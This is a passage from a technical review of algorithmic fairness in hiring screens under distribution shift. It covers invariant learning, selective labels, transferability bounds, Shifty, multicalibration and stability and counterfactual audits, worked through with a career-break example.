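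Adding environments can also rule out useful features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each additional environment tightens the invariance condition, so fewer features can satisfy it. A feature that works at 20 employers but fails at the 21st would have to be dropped, even if the vendor's next client resembles the first 20.

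### When nobody recorded the environment

Some datasets don't include the source of each record. For these, the procedure by Creager and colleagues infers two environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model, called the reference model. It gives each record a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRMv1 penalty. IRM or group DRO can then train a new model on the two environments.

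Suppose the reference model in the career-break example relies only on the break. It correctly predicts the performance of 1,250 of the 2,000 people in the source population: 900 without a break who do well and 350 with a break who do poorly. These people form one environment, and the other 750 form the second. A break then always means poor performance in the first environment and good performance in the second, so an invariant method will discard it.

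The procedure was tested on census data in which race and sex predicted income in training, but the relation reversed in the test set. It reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for ERM, without information about which features were sensitive. On online comments, it raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% achieved by group DRO with known groups. But for the comments, the researchers chose each method's settings using group labels in the validation data.

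Lin and colleagues tested the same procedure on two sets of coloured digits that match their cases A and B. In the first set, the digit's shape is stable and its colour is misleading, and in the second the roles are swapped.

| Accuracy after the misleading relation reverses | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environments inferred from ERM's mistakes | 67.2% | 17.8% |
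| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because Creager's procedure succeeds by adding an assumption that pooled data can't confirm, which is that whatever the reference model relies on is unstable. In the career-break example, the 2,000 records would split the same way even if breaks predicted performance equally well at every employer in the country, and the method would discard a useful feature. Creager and colleagues found the same dependence when they reduced the share of wrong labels in their digit data below 10%. ERM then learned the digits' shape, and training on the inferred environments made the new model ignore it.

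Extra information about each record can replace the assumption. Lin and colleagues propose dividing records by information such as time or place, and searching for the division that most exposes unstable features. They prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient under their assumptions. The extra information must not help predict the outcome once the stable features are known, and for every unstable feature, some division must produce groups in which its relation to the outcome differs. In hiring, an application date might qualify. A performance bonus would not, because it is an effect of the outcome, nor would on-the-job training, because it is a cause.

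In one of their tests, a model had to recognise smiles in photographs where gender was a misleading clue, without being told anyone's gender. With seven other annotations, such as whether a person looked young or wore glasses, worst-case accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ERM. With just one annotation, it didn't improve on ERM. IRM, which had gender labels, reached 75.0%.

### Choosing environments for a hiring screen

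A vendor with labelled records still has to decide what counts as an environment.

| Division | Differences it may expose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Pay policies, and how easily people return from a break | Clients may share a vendor, an appraisal form or a type of applicant |
| Region | Parental leave, pay gaps, the meaning of a postcode | One company may apply the same appraisal rules everywhere |
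| Year | New software, slumps, changes in who applies | A few adjacent years may be almost identical, or the standard for good performance may change |
| Job type | Whether continuity matters to the work | "Good performance" may mean something different in each job |

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, explains which differences are useful. If previous salary is an effect of performance, a vendor needs employers that differ in how performance affects pay, or salary will look stable. If skill is a cause of performance, the vendor also needs applicants' skills to differ between employers, or a model that leaves skill out may look stable too. But the way performance depends on its causes has to stay the same everywhere. The first career-break target violates this requirement, so an invariant method would reject the break even if it is a cause at the source. Comparing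 very different jobs could lead the method to reject most features for the same reason.

Statistical tests of invariance can also be unreliable. Patel tried two natural designs with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, and they gave false alarms 49% and 100% of the time.

The opposite danger is that all the environments share an accidental regularity, as the online comments probably did with length. If recruiters' decisions serve as the outcome and the recruiters all distrust career breaks, adding clients with the same habit only makes the link between career breaks and rejection look more reliable. A vendor can also create such regularities by screening applicants for many clients. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would explain. If the same kinds of people are missing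 from the clients' later personnel records, those records are not independent evidence about what predicts performance.

### Outcomes known only for people hired

The lack of outcomes for rejected applicants, which researchers call the selective labels problem, can also create differences between environments that don't exist among applicants as a whole.

Two hypothetical employers have identical applicants. At both, 60% of applicants without a career break would do well in the job. Half of those with a break have strong references, and the other half have weak ones. Among applicants with a break, 50% of those with strong references would do well, compared with 10% of those with weak references. Employer A ignores references, while employer B hires people with a break only if their references are strong.

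| Share who do well | All applicants | Hired by A | Hired by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a break | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With a break | 30% | 30% | 50% |

If the records leave out references, breaks appear to matter much more at A than at B, and an invariant method would reject breaks as an unstable feature. If the records include references, the difference disappears, because people with the same career history and references do equally well at both employers. Selection on recorded features changes who is in the data but not the outcomes of people with the same recorded features. Selection on something unrecorded, such as an interviewer's impression, can change both.

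Selection can also hide a real difference. If the source employer chose people with a break so carefully that 60% of them did well, its records would match those of the first target, where 60% of all applicants with a break do well.

Using data only on people who were hired can also distort comparisons between groups. If employer B hires everyone except people with both a break and weak references, 57.5% of the women and 59.5% of the men it hires do well. Among all its applicants, with breaks as common as in the original example, 48% of the women and 57% of the men would do well. Someone who judged B's applicants by its staff would think the base rates were almost equal, and would misjudge the trade-off involved in demographic parity there.

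The original screen leaves an even larger gap because it rejects everyone with a break. Patel notes that invariance is meaningful only for feature values that occur in all the environments compared, so records from employers that used this screen can't show whether breaks matter. To find out, an employer would have to hire some of the people the screen rejects and wait for the results. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) points out that candidates' true quality often becomes visible only in the long term.

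## What can be guaranteed about a population not yet seen?

Before an employer uses a screen at a new site, it has no outcomes from there and may not know who will apply. Any guarantee of fairness at that site depends on what the employer knows about the applicants and what it assumes has stayed the same.

### With nothing known

The original career-break screen rejects everyone who has had a career break, which at the source is 40% of women and 10% of men. If those figures were reversed at a new site, the screen would pass 90% of women and 60% of men. The impact ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group. The source records can't rule out such a site, because they describe only the source.

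If we know exactly who will apply, we can calculate the selection rates but not the error rates. The table shows two possible sites whose applicants look just like those at the source. At both sites, 60% of people without a break would do well.

| Women / men | Nobody with a break would do well | Everyone with a break would do well |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% / 90% | 60% / 90% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 47% / 84% |
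| False positive rate | 38% / 78% | 100% / 100% |

Equal opportunity holds exactly at the first site and fails by 37 points at the second, while false positive rates differ at the first site and match at the second. An employer with complete source records and a full list of the new applicants still couldn't tell which of the two sites it was dealing with.

Only screens that give everybody the same chance of passing, such as a lottery, satisfy parity and equalized odds in every population. If a screen passes one kind of applicant more often than another, a population could exist in which the men are all of the first kind and the women all of the second, and the screen would pass men more often than women. A guarantee for a useful screen therefore has to exclude some populations by assumption.

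### With a limit on the size of the shift

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee only for populations close enough to the source. The developer chooses a measure of distance and a limit for each group, and the guarantee is the largest fairness gap the screen could have in any population within those limits. The developer doesn't need to know why the population changes, so the guarantee also covers applicants who rewrite their CVs in response to the screen.

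This maximum is hard to calculate in general, but there are simple formulas for two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, where people with the same features and group keep the same chance of a good outcome,

parity gap at target ≤ parity gap at source + Σₐ √( rₐ (1 − rₐ) · Vₐ ).

Here rₐ is the selection rate of group a at the source, and Vₐ is the variance of the weights given to people in that group. Each person's weight is how common their features are in the group at the target relative to the source. If the group's features haven't changed, every weight is 1 and Vₐ is zero. The formula holds because the change in a group's selection rate equals the covariance between the weights and the decisions, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

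In the second career-break target, men have breaks as often as women. The weights for men are again 4 and 2/3, so V is 1 and the bound on the change in their selection rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.3. This bound is tight, because men's selection rate fell by exactly 30 points. But the formula doesn't account for the direction of the change, so the 30 points are added to the 30-point gap at the source. The resulting limit on the gap is 60 points, while the true gap is zero. If the share of women with a break had risen from 40% to 70% and men's share had stayed at its source level, the gap would have been 60 points and the bound exact.

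The bound is less useful when an employer selects very few people. Suppose a screen selects 2% of each group and V is only 0.01 for both. Each selection rate could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.4%, so the bound allows an impact ratio as low as 0.18.

The second formula is for label shift within each group, where only the base rates change. If the base rate of group a can change by at most Bₐ, then for two groups

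parity gap at target ≤ parity gap at source + Σₐ Bₐ · |TPRₐ − FPRₐ|.

If each group's base rate can move by up to 20 points, a screen with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups could widen the parity gap by up to 24 points. For a screen with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the limit is 8 points. A more informative screen therefore has a weaker guarantee, which Chen and colleagues describe as a direct trade-off.

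They compared both formulas with real changes in American census data from 2014 to 2018, covering about 1.6 million people in all fifty states. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. Neither assumption holds exactly in such data, so the researchers first measured how much each variable had shifted. Between states, race, sex, working hours and type of employer shifted most, with scores from 0.03 to 0.26, compared with 0.0001 for income. Within states over time, income scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01. They therefore used the covariate formula for moves between states and the label formula for moves from 2014 to 2018.

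For moves over time, the bound on the parity gap was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For moves between states, the bound was useful only for some thresholds. These results are moderately encouraging, but the match over time doesn't prove that label shift was the cause, because rising pay could have produced the same pattern by changing the outcome for people with the same features.

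An employer would also have to supply the limits itself. It can estimate Vₐ from a sample of new applicants, but Bₐ is a limit on changes in performance that nobody has yet observed. If both kinds of shift happen together, adding the two formulas is valid only with further information about the populations in between.

### With known or bounded group proportions

An employer may be able to predict some features of its future applicants, such as their ages. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) use this kind of knowledge in a family of algorithms called Shifty. They assume that the proportions of some demographic groups change but that the joint distribution of features, outcomes and protected attribute within each group stays the same.

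The groups can differ from those the fairness metric compares. A change in the share of women doesn't affect metrics that describe each sex separately, as the career-break example showed, but a change in the age distribution can. Suppose 20% of women under 35 and 60% of older women have had a career break, compared with 10% of men at any age. If half of each sex is over 35, the impact ratio is 0.67, as before. It rises to 0.80 if a fifth are over 35 and falls to 0.53 if four fifths are.

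Shifty first trains a candidate model, then tests it on the source data. The user defines unfairness as a number g that is positive when the model is unfair. For example, g could be the share of well-qualified women whom the screen rejects, minus a tolerance of 30%. The test weights each person by how common their demographic group will be at the target relative to the source, and calculates an upper confidence limit for g:

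weighted average + (standard deviation / √N) · t − tolerance,

where N is the number of relevant records and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Shifty returns the model only if this limit is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". If the user knows only a range for each group's proportion, the algorithm searches the range for the mix with the highest limit and applies the test there.

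Suppose the source data include 400 well-qualified women, half of them over 35, and a candidate model rejects 15% of the younger women and 35% of the older ones. The average rejection rate is 25%, with an upper limit of 28.6% at 95% confidence, so the model passes if the age mix stays the same. If up to 70% of these women could be over 35 in the target population, the highest possible average is 29% and its upper limit is about 33%, so Shifty would return no solution.

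The probability that Shifty returns an unfair model is guaranteed to be at most δ, which is 5% in this example. Returning nothing counts as fair by definition, so an algorithm that never returned a model would also satisfy the guarantee. The t-test version is exact only if the weighted values follow a normal distribution.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult census data and on records of Brazilian students, using university entrance exam scores to predict the students' later grades. After the demographic mix changed, models from earlier fairness methods sometimes broke the fairness limits they were meant to satisfy, but Shifty's models did not. With enough training data, Shifty's models were as accurate as those without a guarantee, and the algorithm rarely failed to find a solution. The researchers created each shift by resampling a fixed population, so Shifty's assumption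 about the shift held exactly. It may not hold for real cohorts of students.

### Keeping the overall selection rate stable

Shifty limits unfairness but not how many people the model selects. An employer with interview slots for 30% of applicants would gain little from a screen that passed 2% of both men and women, although it would satisfy parity. Taturyan and colleagues offer a method that controls both. Since the parity gap is the slope of the line that relates the overall selection rate to a group's share of the population, the method keeps this line close to a chosen level t by limiting

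average of (overall selection rate − t)² over a range of group shares.

This quantity equals the variance of the selection rate over the range plus the squared distance between its average and t. A small value therefore means that the selection rate is nearly constant across the range and close to t. To achieve this, the software trains 30 models on copies of the source data, each weighted to represent a different mix of groups, then finds the most accurate way to average their predictions within the limit. The developer only needs to know a range that contains the future mix. With unlimited data, a tolerance of 1 point for the parity gap and a range from 5% to 95%, the overall selection rate would stay within about 0.7 points of t.

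Like Shifty, the method assumes that features and outcomes within each group don't change. Real populations don't always meet this assumption. In one test, the researchers trained models on data from 80,000 Californians to predict incomes above $50,000, then applied them in 11 other states where 68% to 95% of residents are White. The fair methods had a parity tolerance of 1 point.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap between White and other residents | Largest distance from the target selection rate in any state |
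|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Training with a parity constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Distributional stability | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

The new method was the most accurate and stayed closest to the target rate, but its parity gap was five times the tolerance. The states differ in more than their mix of groups, as Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't fully apply.

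Shifty kept the parity gap below 1 point, but its selection rate was as much as 40 points from the target. Its accuracy of 65.1% suggests that it achieved the small gap by making nearly the same prediction for everyone, since a model that predicted that nobody earned over $50,000 would be right about 63% of the time nationally. On the Adult data, Shifty was up to 30 points less accurate than ordinary training. On Adult and COMPAS, up to half of its runs at a given tolerance returned no solution, and the comparison excludes those runs.

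These results are much worse than those Giguere and colleagues reported. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and it used Shifty's version for unknown proportions with tolerances as strict as half a point. Still, it gives some idea of how much results can worsen when a guarantee has to cover an uncertain future mix under a tight limit.

### Scores that hold up under many reweightings

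A population can change in many features at once, not just in its mix of demographic groups. In 2022 Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and colleagues proposed multicalibration as protection against a whole family of such changes. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends their work, explains the central condition. The developer chooses a class of weighting functions c, each of which makes some kinds of people count for more and others for less, and trains a score s so that

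| E_source[ c(X) · (Y − s(X)) ] | ≤ α for every c in the class.

The score's average error must stay close to zero however the developer reweights the source data within this class. This condition is called multi-accuracy. Multicalibration is stricter because it applies the condition separately to people with similar scores.

The link to unseen populations takes one step. Under covariate shift, let w(X) be how common a set of features is at the target relative to the source. Then

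E_target[ Y − s(X) ] = E_source[ w(X) · (Y − s(X)) ].

If w is one of the functions in the class, the average error at the target is also at most α, even though the developer never saw the target. If w is only close to a function in the class, the guarantee weakens as the gap between them grows. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which applies the idea to estimates of treatment effects, describes the result as a small bias on any population within a broad class of unknown shifts. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) shows that the calibration itself can partly carry over to the target under covariate shift.

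In the career-break example, a score of 30% for people with a break and 60% for everyone else is correct for both sexes at the source. At the second target, these scores correctly predict that 48% of men will do well, down from 57%. An employer could use such scores to forecast how many suitable men and women will apply at a new site. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the scores, not the equality of decisions based on them. Rejecting everyone who scores below 50% reproduces the original career-break screen, with all its gaps in selection and error rates.

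Multicalibration therefore protects sufficiency, the condition that a score means the same thing for each group, better than it protects parity or equalized odds. The developer also has to choose the class in advance. A larger class is more likely to contain the shift that occurs, but it requires more data.

### With applicants but no outcomes

Once people have applied at the new site, the employer knows their features, and perhaps their sex or race, but not how they will perform. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses such data to train a new predictor. It assumes that people with the same features and group have the same chance of a good outcome at both sites.

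Training is a game between two sides. One side chooses predictions that minimise error plus a penalty for unequal true positive rates in the target population. The other chooses the unknown target outcomes to make this total as large as possible. Its choices must reproduce the observed feature averages among good performers when applied to the source population, and must match an estimate of how many people in each group will do well in the target population. A predictor that does well in this game should also do well on the real outcomes, which are unlikely to be as unfavourable.

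The resulting predictions are more cautious about unfamiliar people. Leaving aside the terms for fairness, the log-odds of a good outcome are

[ P_source(x) / P_target(x) ] · (a weighted sum of the features).

If an applicant's features are equally common at both sites and the sum is 2, the predicted chance is 88%. If those features are four times as common at the target as at the source, the ratio is 1/4 and the predicted chance falls to 62%. The predicted chance approaches 50% for people whom the source hardly covers.

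The researchers tested the method on four datasets, covering reoffending, credit, drug use and heart disease, with three strengths of shift in each. It had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 cases, and in four of those its error was also no higher than the best alternative's. On the heart data, it had the smallest gap but slightly higher error. Results on the drug data depended heavily on how accurately the researchers estimated the ratio P_source / P_target. The researchers created the shifts by sampling people according to their features and group, so the assumption about outcomes held by design.

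Asiaee and Aryan also use data on applicants whose outcomes are unknown, but their algorithm, TAP-GPPS, relies, like their theorems, on the assumption that only the base rates change within each group.

First, it estimates each group's new base rate π. One way is to solve the formula for the selection rate:

π = (selection rate at target − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a screen with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 now selects 38% of a group, the group's base rate must be (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 30%.

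Second, it corrects the scores. Let w₁ be the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ the same ratio for poor performers. A source score p becomes

w₁p / (w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)p).

If the base rate has dropped from 50% to 30%, w₁ is 0.6 and w₀ is 1.4, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

Third, it sets a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same selection rate. It tries several such rates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate this error without outcomes because, under the assumption, each group's error rate is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR.

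On Adult data resampled to base rates of 15% and 40%, the algorithm cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With base rates of 20% and 25%, restoring parity lowered accuracy by only half a point. Other fairness metrics can worsen by more than accuracy does. On artificial data where the two groups' base rates had swapped, the parity gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalized odds gap rose from about 0.03 to 0.15, and the gap in predictive parity rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Without the adjustment, the small equalized odds gap would have carried over to the target.

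The same experiment included a simpler method that equalised selection rates using the original, uncorrected scores. Its parity gap was almost as small, at 0.023. Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so an employer that knows each applicant's features and group can equalise the rates at the new site without assuming anything about performance. Parity is the only metric here that an employer can guarantee from applicant data alone, apart from sampling error. However, the employer has to apply different thresholds to different groups, and the accuracy of the resulting decisions still depends on assumptions about outcomes.

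### When the proxy's meaning changes

At the first career-break target, the applicants are identical to those at the source, but 60% of people with a break do well instead of 30%. Most of these methods would find nothing wrong there:

- The covariate formula gives every applicant a weight of 1, so V is zero and the bound allows no change.
- Shifty and distributional stability prepare for a different mix of groups, but the mix is the same.
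- A multicalibrated score still predicts that 48% of women will do well, when 60% do.
- The method of Rezaei and colleagues finds a density ratio of 1 everywhere, so it treats the site as if it were the source.
- TAP-GPPS calculates a base rate for women of (0.60 − 0.46) / (0.75 − 0.46) = 48% and leaves their scores unchanged.

An analyst using any of these methods would expect the true positive rates to be the same as in the source population, but they have fallen for both sexes. Each method fills in the missing outcomes using a relation from the source, either the outcome for given features, the features for a given outcome, or both within each group. The methods all fail because none of these relations still holds here. More applicants wouldn't help, because the change can't be detected from their features.

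The general guarantee of Chen and colleagues is an exception, because the developer can choose a distance that includes outcomes. In this example, that means setting limits on q, the share of people with a break who would do well at the new site. Applications show how many women and men have had a break, and the performance of the people hired shows that 60% of those without one do well. The true positive rates are then

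360 / (360 + 400q) for women and 540 / (540 + 100q) for men.

With no limit on q, the gap could be anything from 0 to 37 points. If q is between 30% and 60%, the gap must be between 20 and 30 points. The employer might have good reason to assume that range from knowledge of the work, such as how often its software changes, but it is still a judgement about the new site.

To replace the judgement with evidence, the employer needs outcomes at that site for people with a break. If a trial showed that q was between 50% and 70%, the gap would be between 27 and 32 points.

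## How can the stability of a fairness result be tested?

A trial at the new site gives the most direct evidence, but it takes time, and the screen may wrongly reject people in the meantime. Auditors can also run quicker tests, most of which use existing records or test applications. Each test varies a different factor, such as the employer, the mix of applicants, one item on a CV or the file format, so a screen can pass one and fail another.

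### Leaving out one employer at a time

A vendor with records from five clients can train its screening model on the data from four clients, measure a fairness metric on the fifth client's data, and repeat this until it has left out each client once. This imitates a move to a new employer, as long as the vendor doesn't use the left-out client's data to choose settings or thresholds.

The vendor should report the spread of the five results, because an average can hide large gaps. Suppose the gaps in true positive rates are −12, −4, 3, 5 and 8 points, where a positive number means qualified men pass more often than qualified women. The average is zero, but at one client qualified men are 12 points less likely to pass than qualified women. The pymetrics figures hid differences between positions in the same way.

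Some of the spread will be due to chance. If each client has 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, and about 80% of them pass, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of 8 points. These five gaps have the same standard deviation, so they would be no evidence of a real difference between clients. With 400 qualified people of each sex per client, the standard deviation due to chance would be only about 3 points. Each gap therefore needs its own margin of error.

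The test can detect only differences among the five clients, so it would miss a bias that recruiters at all five share. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) points out that testing on several datasets supports only limited conclusions if the datasets are too similar, or if nobody can fully describe how they differ. A failure is more informative than a pass because it shows that the result doesn't carry over even among existing clients, but it doesn't show why.

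### Finding which relation moved

Schrouff and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find out what had changed between their medical populations. It needs records from both environments and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. For each variable in the graph, the analyst takes these steps:

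1. Split the records from each environment into two parts. Use the first part to train a classifier that predicts the environment from the variable's parents.
2. Use the classifier to calculate weights that make the parents equally distributed in both environments.
3. Draw random samples from the second part, apply the weights, and compare the variable's average in the two environments.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and test whether the differences are consistently above or below zero.

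If a variable has no parents, the analyst compares it directly. For high-dimensional data such as photographs, the researchers instead compared a summary produced by a model trained on the source.

In the career-break example, sex influences breaks, and both may influence performance. The share of men who would do well falls from 57% at the source to 48% at the second target, where men have breaks as often as women. To test whether the relation between breaks and performance has changed, the procedure weights each man by the inverse of how common his career history is at his site, so that the groups with and without a break have equal total weight. The weighted share is (30% + 60%) / 2 = 45% at both sites, so the test finds a change only in how common breaks are. At the first target, the weighted share is 60%, which shows that the relation has changed there.

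Schrouff and colleagues validated the test by comparing random halves of the same dermatology data. It gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended, though this rate varied more in small samples. They then removed some of the younger patients with one skin condition from the source data, and the test correctly identified the changes in age and in that condition.

The conclusion can be wrong if the graph is wrong. Suppose an analyst draws performance as a cause of career breaks. The procedure would then compare how common breaks are among people who perform equally well. At the first target, the share of women with a break rises from 25% to 40% among good performers and falls from 54% to 40% among poor ones. These changes almost cancel in the weighted average, which goes from 39% to 40%, and the same happens among men. The analyst would probably conclude that only the base rates had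 changed and that the equalized odds gap had therefore carried over, when it had not. Comparing good and poor performers separately would reveal the problem.

Even with outcomes from the target, a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to find potential problems, not to certify that a feature is invariant. They also warn that the test can't detect changes in unrecorded variables.

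### Searching for the worst mix of applicants

When no target data exist, an auditor can search the source data for a group of people on whom the system does badly. In the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the auditor chooses some variables whose distribution must stay fixed, others whose distribution may change, and a share q of the population. The software then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average error:

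worst-case error = max_h E[h · error] / q, subject to E[h | fixed variables] = q.

Here h, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each kind of person that the subpopulation includes, and it can depend only on the fixed and changeable variables. The condition keeps the same share of people at every value of the fixed variables, so if age is fixed, for example, the search can't produce a much older population.

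The researchers applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from emergency department records. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let the pattern of laboratory tests change. Doctors at the original hospital ordered one test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the original patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for this subpopulation and well within its 95% confidence interval. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two hospitals in the same network.

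The method measures average error, but an auditor could apply it to fairness by running it separately on qualified women and qualified men and counting each rejection as an error. However, the worst cases for the two groups might occur at different employers.

In the career-break example, the screen misjudges 30% of people with a break and 40% of people without one at the source. If the search holds sex fixed and varies how common breaks are, the worst error it can find is 40%, however small the subpopulation. But the error at the first target is 45%, because the screen misjudges 60% of people with a break there. The search underestimates the possible error because it doesn't change how breaks relate to performance.

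An auditor can include that possibility by fixing sex and breaks and letting performance change. The worst half of the population then has an error of 75%, which covers the first target but is so pessimistic that hardly any screen would pass. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a similar example, where the worst case with no limit on the shift is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. The paper recommends limiting the size of the shift, which again requires judging what is realistic.

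The search also can't cover situations absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that one can't reliably predict how a model will perform in intensive care from emergency department records. Estimates for small subpopulations also require large datasets, because the variance of the estimate grows with 1/q², where q is the subpopulation's share of the population. An estimate for a tenth of the population has 25 times the variance of one for half of it, other things being equal.

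### Changing one item on an application

A counterfactual audit gives a system two versions of an application that differ only in a protected attribute or a proxy for it, and compares the scores. Two papers from August 2026 automate these audits for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to sort and rank applications.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, had language models write résumés without signs of identity, then produce nine variants of each. The variants combined changes in sex, ethnic origin, age, commuting distance, languages and disability. Ranking software ordered 100 candidates for each of five jobs by how closely their résumés matched the job description. The researchers calculated nine metrics for the neutral version and each variant. Of the resulting 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation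 and none failed.

Average scores shifted by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in the ranking, and 8% to 16% of those in the top ten dropped out. The largest movement was for the variant describing an older woman with a disability, and it was one of the four results that needed investigation. The other three concerned the quality of the ranking, including one for the neutral résumés. No variant changed only irrelevant wording, so we can't tell how much of the movement was due to the protected attributes and how much to the rewriting.

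The design is also weak at detecting a penalty applied equally to a whole group. The software ranked each résumé only against others of the same variant, so older women competed only with each other. Deducting the same amount from every older woman's score would not have changed their order, so the eight of nine metrics that depend only on rank would not have changed either. Only the comparison of average scores could have revealed the penalty. In a real applicant pool, where older women compete with everyone else, such a penalty could keep them off the shortlist.

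Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, alters real records instead of writing new ones. The method sets a person's protected attributes to those of the advantaged group, recalculates the score, and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tested this on models trained for the purpose because commercial systems were not available. The method changed 8.0% of decisions on the Adult census data, where high income stood in for selection, and 2.7% on COMPAS. The size of the score change helped human reviewers find people whom the model had rejected because of their protected attributes. On Adult, the 5% of decisions with the largest changes included 55% of these people, while reviewing the same number of people by group membership found only 6%.

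Replacing every flagged decision on Adult with its counterfactual raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to features correlated with sex, such as education and working hours. Most of the improvement came from rejecting people who had been selected. Only 0.9% of people went from rejection to selection, while about 7.1% went from selection to rejection, and the share selected fell from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

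Neither audit tests whether a proxy still predicts the outcome. If z and z′ are two values of the proxy and w stands for everything else on the application, a counterfactual audit measures

s(w, z) − s(w, z′).

This expression does not include the outcome Y. When an auditor removes the career break from a CV, the original screen switches from rejecting the applicant to accepting them at both the source and the first target, although breaks predict performance at only one of them. When the auditor changes only the applicant's name, the screen passes at both sites but still rejects everyone with a break. The audit shows how a system uses an item on the application, and that use stays the same when the system moves to a new employer, unless something like a prompt describing the company changes the system's behaviour.

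In the first paper, the researchers assigned each candidate's suitability by a fixed rule and kept it the same in every variant. The metrics for qualified candidates therefore show whether the software treats a suitable candidate consistently, but not whether its criteria for suitability match performance at any employer.

### Scoring the same person twice

Psychologists measure a personality test's test-retest reliability by giving the test to the same people twice and correlating the results. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted candidates' personalities from résumés or online profiles. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions and had no access to the models. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they scored material from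 94 graduate students in technical subjects, changing one aspect at a time where possible.

For decisions about individuals, they used 0.90 as the minimum correlation and 0.95 as the desirable one. The table shows each product's lowest and highest correlations across the personality traits it scored.

| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
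| A link to the person's LinkedIn profile in the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Time of scoring, a month apart, with the same résumé | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Some of these differences are weaker evidence of instability than others. People update their profiles over several months, so the last row partly reflects real changes in the input. The researchers also scored the two résumé versions in the second row about four months apart. But file format has nothing to do with personality, and Crystal still rated two people about twice as high for "steadiness" when their résumé was a PDF instead of plain text. The effect was reversed for two others.

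Humantic AI's results arose because the system permanently connected an email address to a LinkedIn link whenever a résumé contained both. It then returned the same personality profile for any later document with that address, even an otherwise blank page. This also inflated the agreement between résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Among the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations between the two sources ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, so their results were essentially unrelated.

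Even with a correlation of 0.90 between two scorings of the same people, about 14% would get a different decision the second time if scores are normally distributed and an employer selects the top half. These changes may not show up in group averages, because people who gain offset people who lose. Crystal's median scores barely moved between file formats, so an auditor comparing selection rates might have found nothing wrong.

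Reliability can also differ between groups. In the file-format test, two of Crystal's traits met the 0.90 minimum overall but fell below it among women. That comparison included only 33 women, so the result justifies further investigation but isn't firm evidence of a difference.

Rhea and colleagues stress that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. The career-break screen would pass a test-retest check perfectly at every site because it rejects the same people each time.

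### Two ways to misread the results

Groups that differ in risk generally have different error rates, so a gap alone doesn't show that a model treats a group badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether differences in the groups' features or outcomes explain the gap. The analyst weights the whole population so that its features match those of one group, calculates the metric, and compares the result with the group's actual value.

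In the source population, the career-break screen classifies 64% of women and 61% of men correctly. It is correct for 70% of people with a break and 60% of people without one. If 40% of the whole population had a break, as 40% of women do, its accuracy would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%, the same as for women. The accuracy gap is therefore explained entirely by the difference in how common breaks are among women and men.

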